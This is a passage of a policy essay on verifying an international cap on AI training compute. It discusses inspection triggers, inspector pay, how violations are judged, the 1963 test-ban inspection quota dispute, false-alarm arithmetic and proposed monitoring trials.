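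A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about one a year, while still catching the cheat 81 per cent of the time. Real checks would be less independent, because an unusual but lawful scientific project could raise a site's power use and network traffic together and so fail both.

Some discrepancies are clear enough to justify an inspection on their own:

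- a registered chip is missing when inspectors count
- a shipment leaves the factory but never reaches its declared destination
- an operator stops sending hashes of its logs
- a site uses much more electricity than its logged work can explain

The parties could write these into the treaty as automatic triggers. When a pattern is vaguer, the operator should first have to answer a question about it within hours, and inspectors should visit only if the answer doesn't fit the data.

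Automatic triggers can also be abused. An intelligence service could tamper with sensors at a rival's data centre to force an inspection, and a cheat who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. Regular random visits would catch some cheats who never set off an alarm. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether an alarm had prompted a particular visit, so a false alarm would do less damage to an honest company's reputation.

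A more basic limitation is that no one reports a secret data centre's activity. Power-grid and chip records might reveal it, but a government can falsify its own grid data. Automatic triggers are best suited to declared sites, while finding hidden ones would still depend on satellites, spies and insiders. The inspectorate could also start inspections of suspected hidden sites, as the IAEA does, so that a government with secret evidence would not have to accuse anyone in public.

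A country can refuse an inspection even when the inspectors request it themselves and no other country has made an accusation. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, after its own samples contradicted the country's declaration and American satellite images pointed to the sites. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the request made the problem public while there was still time to negotiate.

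### Hiring and keeping inspectors

An AI inspectorate would need far more people than the OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, so placing two inspectors at each would take between 670 and 2,650 people. Fewer would be needed in practice, because many of these sites have no AI chips.

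Inspectors' pay could be a bigger obstacle than their number. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who build advanced AI models may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. AI companies would try to hire away the best inspectors, whereas chemical weapons inspectors get few such offers.

Most of the work doesn't require people who could build a leading model. Technicians can count chips and check seals, and auditors can trace purchases. The inspectorate would need a smaller group of specialists to examine logs and supervise reruns. Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about half the estimated price of a single 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Governments could afford that, though they might object to paying international officials more than heads of state.

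The researchers also warn against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, which has forced experienced staff to leave. AI inspectors would need time to learn how operators hide things, and would have to keep retraining, since the researchers expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Longer contracts would help, but an inspector who hoped to join an AI company afterwards might still be reluctant to offend it. The inspectorate could pay departing staff for two years and bar them during that time from working for any company they had inspected.

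## Judging the evidence and responding to a violation

Suppose inspectors report that a warehouse held 9,000 unregistered chips, that its electricity bills were consistent with several weeks of heavy computing, and that the owner refused to hand over the logs. Somebody then has to decide whether the owner broke the agreement and how to respond.

Under the CWC, inspectors report facts, and governments decide whether a state has broken the treaty and how to respond. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, explain that the Executive Council and the full membership judge each case on its merits. The treaty sets no fixed penalties for particular breaches, but members can refer the most serious cases to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's staff go further than CWC inspectors and draw a conclusion about each state's compliance every year.

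Leaving the verdict to governments keeps inspectors out of politics, but it also lets governments avoid reaching one. Trapp and Tang note that three years after the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW had still not formally concluded whether Russia had broken the treaty.

### Who would decide for AI

An AI treaty could give the decision to a council of states, a panel of technical experts, or the United States and China jointly.

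| Decider | Likely speed | Who could block a finding | Main reason for distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of states | Weeks to years | A large enough minority | Members tend to side with their allies |
| Technical panel | Days | Nobody, if a majority of experts is enough | Governments may doubt the experts' independence |
| United States and China | Days if they agree | Either of them | Each would be judging itself, and other countries would have no say |

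Councils have been slow to respond to violations. Syria lost its OPCW voting rights four years after the attacks that led to the penalty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA's 35-member board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December.

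Two powers can act faster as long as both want the agreement to survive. Under the first START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, American and Russian officials settled disputes in a confidential commission that needed both sides' consent. The commission for its successor, New START, stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles also broke down. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019, though no neutral body had ruled on the charge.

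A panel would be best at narrow questions, such as whether a cluster was on the register or a run exceeded the limit. Neither government is likely to let a panel decide on lasting penalties. But the treaty could let the panel stop a suspect cluster for two weeks, or longer if the council extended the stop. At $2 an hour per chip, stopping 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost their owner about $67 million, so the treaty should require compensation for owners whom the panel later clears.

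### Three inspections or seven

Whoever judges the evidence will need to know how much doubt is acceptable. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on this in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, when the Soviets offered three inspections a year of suspicious underground shocks and the Americans wanted seven.

*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean 1963) explains the number of inspections the United States demanded. Arthur Dean, who had led the American negotiators, wanted one inspection for every five unexplained events. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which would have meant 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, so the United States would have asked for up to 20. Better instruments then let it reduce its demand to between eight and ten, and finally to seven.

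Moscow rejected any such ratio. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought more than three inspections a year amounted to spying. Soviet officials also left talks with Dean believing that he had offered two to four, which Dean denied.

Nothing in seismology makes one in five the right proportion of events to inspect, although the American ratio looked scientific. Inspectors choosing events at random would miss any single disguised test four times out of five. Officials tolerated this because they thought one small test would be of little use to the Soviet Union, and a series would give inspectors several chances.

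The table shows the chance that random inspections would include at least one disguised test.

| Inspections a year | One test among 60 events | Five tests among 60 events | Five tests among 30 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 43% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% | 76% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | Over 99% |

For example, if five of 60 events are tests and the rest are earthquakes, and inspectors visit three events at random, the chance that all three are earthquakes is 55/60 × 54/59 × 53/58, or about 77 per cent.

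The last column reflects an estimate in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). William Foster, head of the American disarmament agency, thought other information might explain up to half of the suspicious events. With those events screened out, three inspections would have been nearly as good as seven without screening.

Officials in Washington still disagreed about how much inspection was enough. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) describes a White House meeting at which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would prevent any significant test. The CIA's director, John McCone, believed the Soviet Union could spread a useful series of tests over several places without being caught. General Maxwell Taylor doubted that inspectors would always find the right spot or reach a conclusion once there.

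In April 1963 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota covering several years, which would have let inspectors save visits for suspicious periods. The governments still disagreed about inspection procedures as well. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections a year. The governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground testing continued for decades.

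### Why governments disagree about adequate verification

Nancy Gallagher (2003) offers a political explanation in *The Politics of Verification*, her history of the test-ban talks. She finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. Daley illustrates her point with the idea of muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed the most favourable conditions for a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out and hide.

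A similarly titled article, *The politics of verification* (1993), is harsher, accusing opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put more weight on military secrets. They argue that monitoring must show enough to deter cheating without giving the other side an advantage in a war. Their mathematical model covers a state that is tempted to arm in secret. Leaving out a small adjustment for time, it keeps to a deal if

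chance that cheating comes to light × what the deal is worth to it ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

Suppose the deal is worth 10 units, an attempt to cheat costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and success would bring a gain of 40. The expected net gain from an attempt is then 3, so cheating must be detected at least 30 per cent of the time to deter it. If success would bring a gain of 100, the required detection rate is 90 per cent. A government that expects a secret AI system to give it a decisive lead would therefore need to be almost certain of getting caught to be deterred. The model also assumes that a state that succeeds will reveal its new weapon to gain leverage. A government with a secret AI system might prefer to use it quietly, so monitors would have to do more of the detection themselves.

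The required monitoring may expose too much. Coe and Vaynman attribute Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in Iraq largely to fear for his own safety. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how weak its defences were.

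Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics causes trouble mainly because the conflict between monitoring and secrecy is so severe. Their account of the 1987 missile treaty suggests politics matters more than they claim. American negotiators reduced the risk by limiting inspections and designing a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of others. But Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. They became more willing to risk the country's secrets, although those secrets were much the same as before.

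### Technologies whose forbidden uses are hard to tell apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why some technologies are easier to control than others. It assesses 24 technologies on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Integration matters because inspectors of a widely used technology will see more unrelated secrets.

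| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses across the army and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles in silos: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern biotechnology and satellites: almost no agreements |

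Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. They suggest that governments regulate how others use AI instead of what they possess, but admit that this means responding after the damage is done.

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is about military uses of AI, which inspectors might have to identify from a system's code. A cap on training compute would ban training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell a military model from a civilian one. They would still have to distinguish training from serving customers, and companies and armies would still use the chips for secret work. A compute cap therefore has better prospects than their forecast implies, especially if the limit is high enough that only very large sites matter.

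### The standard used against the biological protocol

Modern biotechnology is also in the dead zone, which partly supports Donald Mahley's 2001 case against the BWC protocol. But the technology can't explain why the American standard changed in the ten months after Mahley told Congress that visits would have real value. In that time, a new president took office and Tóth's compromise text appeared, but the text's limits on visits were largely what American negotiators had wanted.

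The United States had accepted more doubt about verifying the ban on chemical weapons. In 1994 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, told senators that he lacked high confidence in detecting small violations of the CWC, but the Senate approved the treaty three years later. A small biological programme can be more dangerous than a small chemical one, so a stricter standard for biological weapons was reasonable. But Mahley argued that even the most intrusive inspections would fail, so no protocol could have met his standard.

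An AI treaty could make such shifts harder by stating its standard in numbers before anyone alleges a violation. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and to do so within a month if the plutonium is ready for use in a bomb. The AI equivalent might be a 90 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP before it is half finished. Politicians would still choose the numbers, but engineers could test whether a proposed system met them.

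### What to do with a thousand alarms

The standard also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose again that a network monitors 1,000 data centres, raises about 120 false alarms a year and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the one real violation. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would then be real.

American officials faced a version of this problem in 1963, when nearly all their suspicious events were earthquakes. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* warned that the proposed test-ban system now looked statistically unsound.

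A single alarm should therefore lead only to a question for the operator. Before anyone makes an accusation, further checks must clear more than 99 per cent of the false alarms without clearing many cheats. In the example below, the first check compares the operator's answer with its records and clears 90 per cent of the honest sites. The second check is a rerun of logged jobs and the third is a visit, and each clears 95 per cent of the honest sites that remain. Each of the three checks also wrongly clears 5 per cent of cheats.

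| After this check | False alarms left each year | Chance that a real violation is still under suspicion | Share of remaining cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alarm | 120 | 90% | 0.7% |
| Operator's answer and records | 12 | 86% | 7% |
| Rerun of logged jobs | 0.6 | 81% | 58% |
| Visit | 0.03 | 77% | 96% |

Inspectors would make one or two visits a year instead of about 120. The figures assume that errors in the different checks are independent, which would not always be true in practice. They also depend on how common cheating is. With one violation every ten years, the final 96 per cent would fall to about 72 per cent.

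The extra checks let some cheats escape, so the parties should require stronger evidence for harsher responses. A 7 per cent chance of a violation is enough to justify rerunning some jobs, but cutting off a country's chip supply on that basis would be reckless. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complies.

### Responding before the run is finished

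Destroying a nerve agent stockpile removes the threat from those weapons, but deleting an AI model may achieve nothing, because the violator can keep a copy on a few disk drives. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model.

The parties therefore have to detect a run, confirm it, decide on a response and put it into effect before the run ends. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If monitors noticed the run after three days, inspectors confirmed it in two more and the owner then had to stop, the run would be about one-sixth complete. If a council took another 30 days to decide, the run would have finished six days before the decision. The same cluster would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, too soon for any council to meet.

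Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so stopping a training run does not erase the model. Inspectors would have to seal those copies when the run stops, but they couldn't recover any that had already left the site.

The usual penalties mostly work too slowly to stop a run, but they can still deter one or reduce its value.

| Response | When it takes effect | What it can achieve after the model exists |
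|---|---|---|
| More inspections | Within days | Show whether the violator is training anything else |
| Suspended chip supply | Over months or years, since installed chips keep working | Limit how many copies of the model the violator can run |
| Loss of market access | Within weeks, if laws are ready | Reduce a company's income from the model |
| Withdrawal by the other parties | After a notice period | Let them resume training, which ends the pause |

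Suspending chip supplies would do the most lasting damage because a copied model still needs hardware to run. But the threat is much stronger against China than against the United States, whose companies and allies control most of the supply chain. It will also weaken as China makes more of its own chips. China would probably want an equivalent penalty it could impose, such as cutting off rare earth metals. Loss of market access would hurt a company far more than a government that wanted the model for its army.

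If a company cheats without its government's knowledge, the government should get a chance to stop the training run and prosecute those responsible. Other countries should impose penalties on the state only if it fails to act. Otherwise officials who discover a violation will have a reason to hide it.

Governments may also fail to respond when the evidence is good. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government usually protects a treaty by avoiding serious action over violations. The United States stayed in the missile treaty for five years after accusing Russia of violating it, which gives this argument some support, although American officials did raise the charge publicly. A fixed minimum response, such as an immediate stop followed by extra inspections, would leave less room for delay.

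The CWC lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an AI treaty should keep the limit and the inspectors in place until the notice period ends. A country could still resume training the day after it left, so the other parties would need to have agreed beforehand on how to respond.

### Testing the system before a treaty

Seismologists began preparing for a complete nuclear test ban long before governments were ready to sign one. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked out how countries could share seismic recordings and use them to detect explosions. The group ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, and its work shaped the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. The treaty has never taken effect, but that system has recorded all six of North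 Korea's nuclear tests.

American and Soviet scientists also tested monitoring methods on each other's territory. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. Two years later each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. These measurements helped them agree on how to check the 150-kiloton limit in a treaty they had signed in 1974, and both ratified the treaty in 1990.

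An AI trial could borrow the format. A neutral referee would secretly tell some data centres to run small forbidden training jobs and others to do only permitted work. One team would try to find the hidden runs, while another would use the same monitoring data to try to learn the operators' secrets. The referee would measure four things:

- the share of hidden runs that the inspectors found
- how often they suspected an honest site
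- how much of each run was complete when they found it
- what the second team learned about models, customers and the pace of research

The trial would have to be fairly large to settle an argument. If inspectors found all 29 hidden runs, the organisers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the system catches at least 90 per cent of runs like those (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). To show that the false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent a month, they would need to monitor honest sites for a total of about 300 months without a false alarm, for example 25 sites for a year. Showing that it was below 0.1 per cent would take ten times as much monitoring.

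Those results would apply only to the kinds of cheating the referee had thought of. Daley therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on which evasion methods to test, with funding disclosed and the tests repeated by independent teams. A trusted panel could keep the most useful evasion methods secret but publish the error rates. American and Chinese teams would each need to try to defeat the equipment, on Nvidia and Huawei chips, because neither government is likely to accept results that only the other produced.

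The trials could also leave behind working equipment that data centre operators could keep running. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of a weaker one, and recommends starting with a limited system that states can expand. A few dozen data centres with meters and sealed logs would be enough for a first trial.
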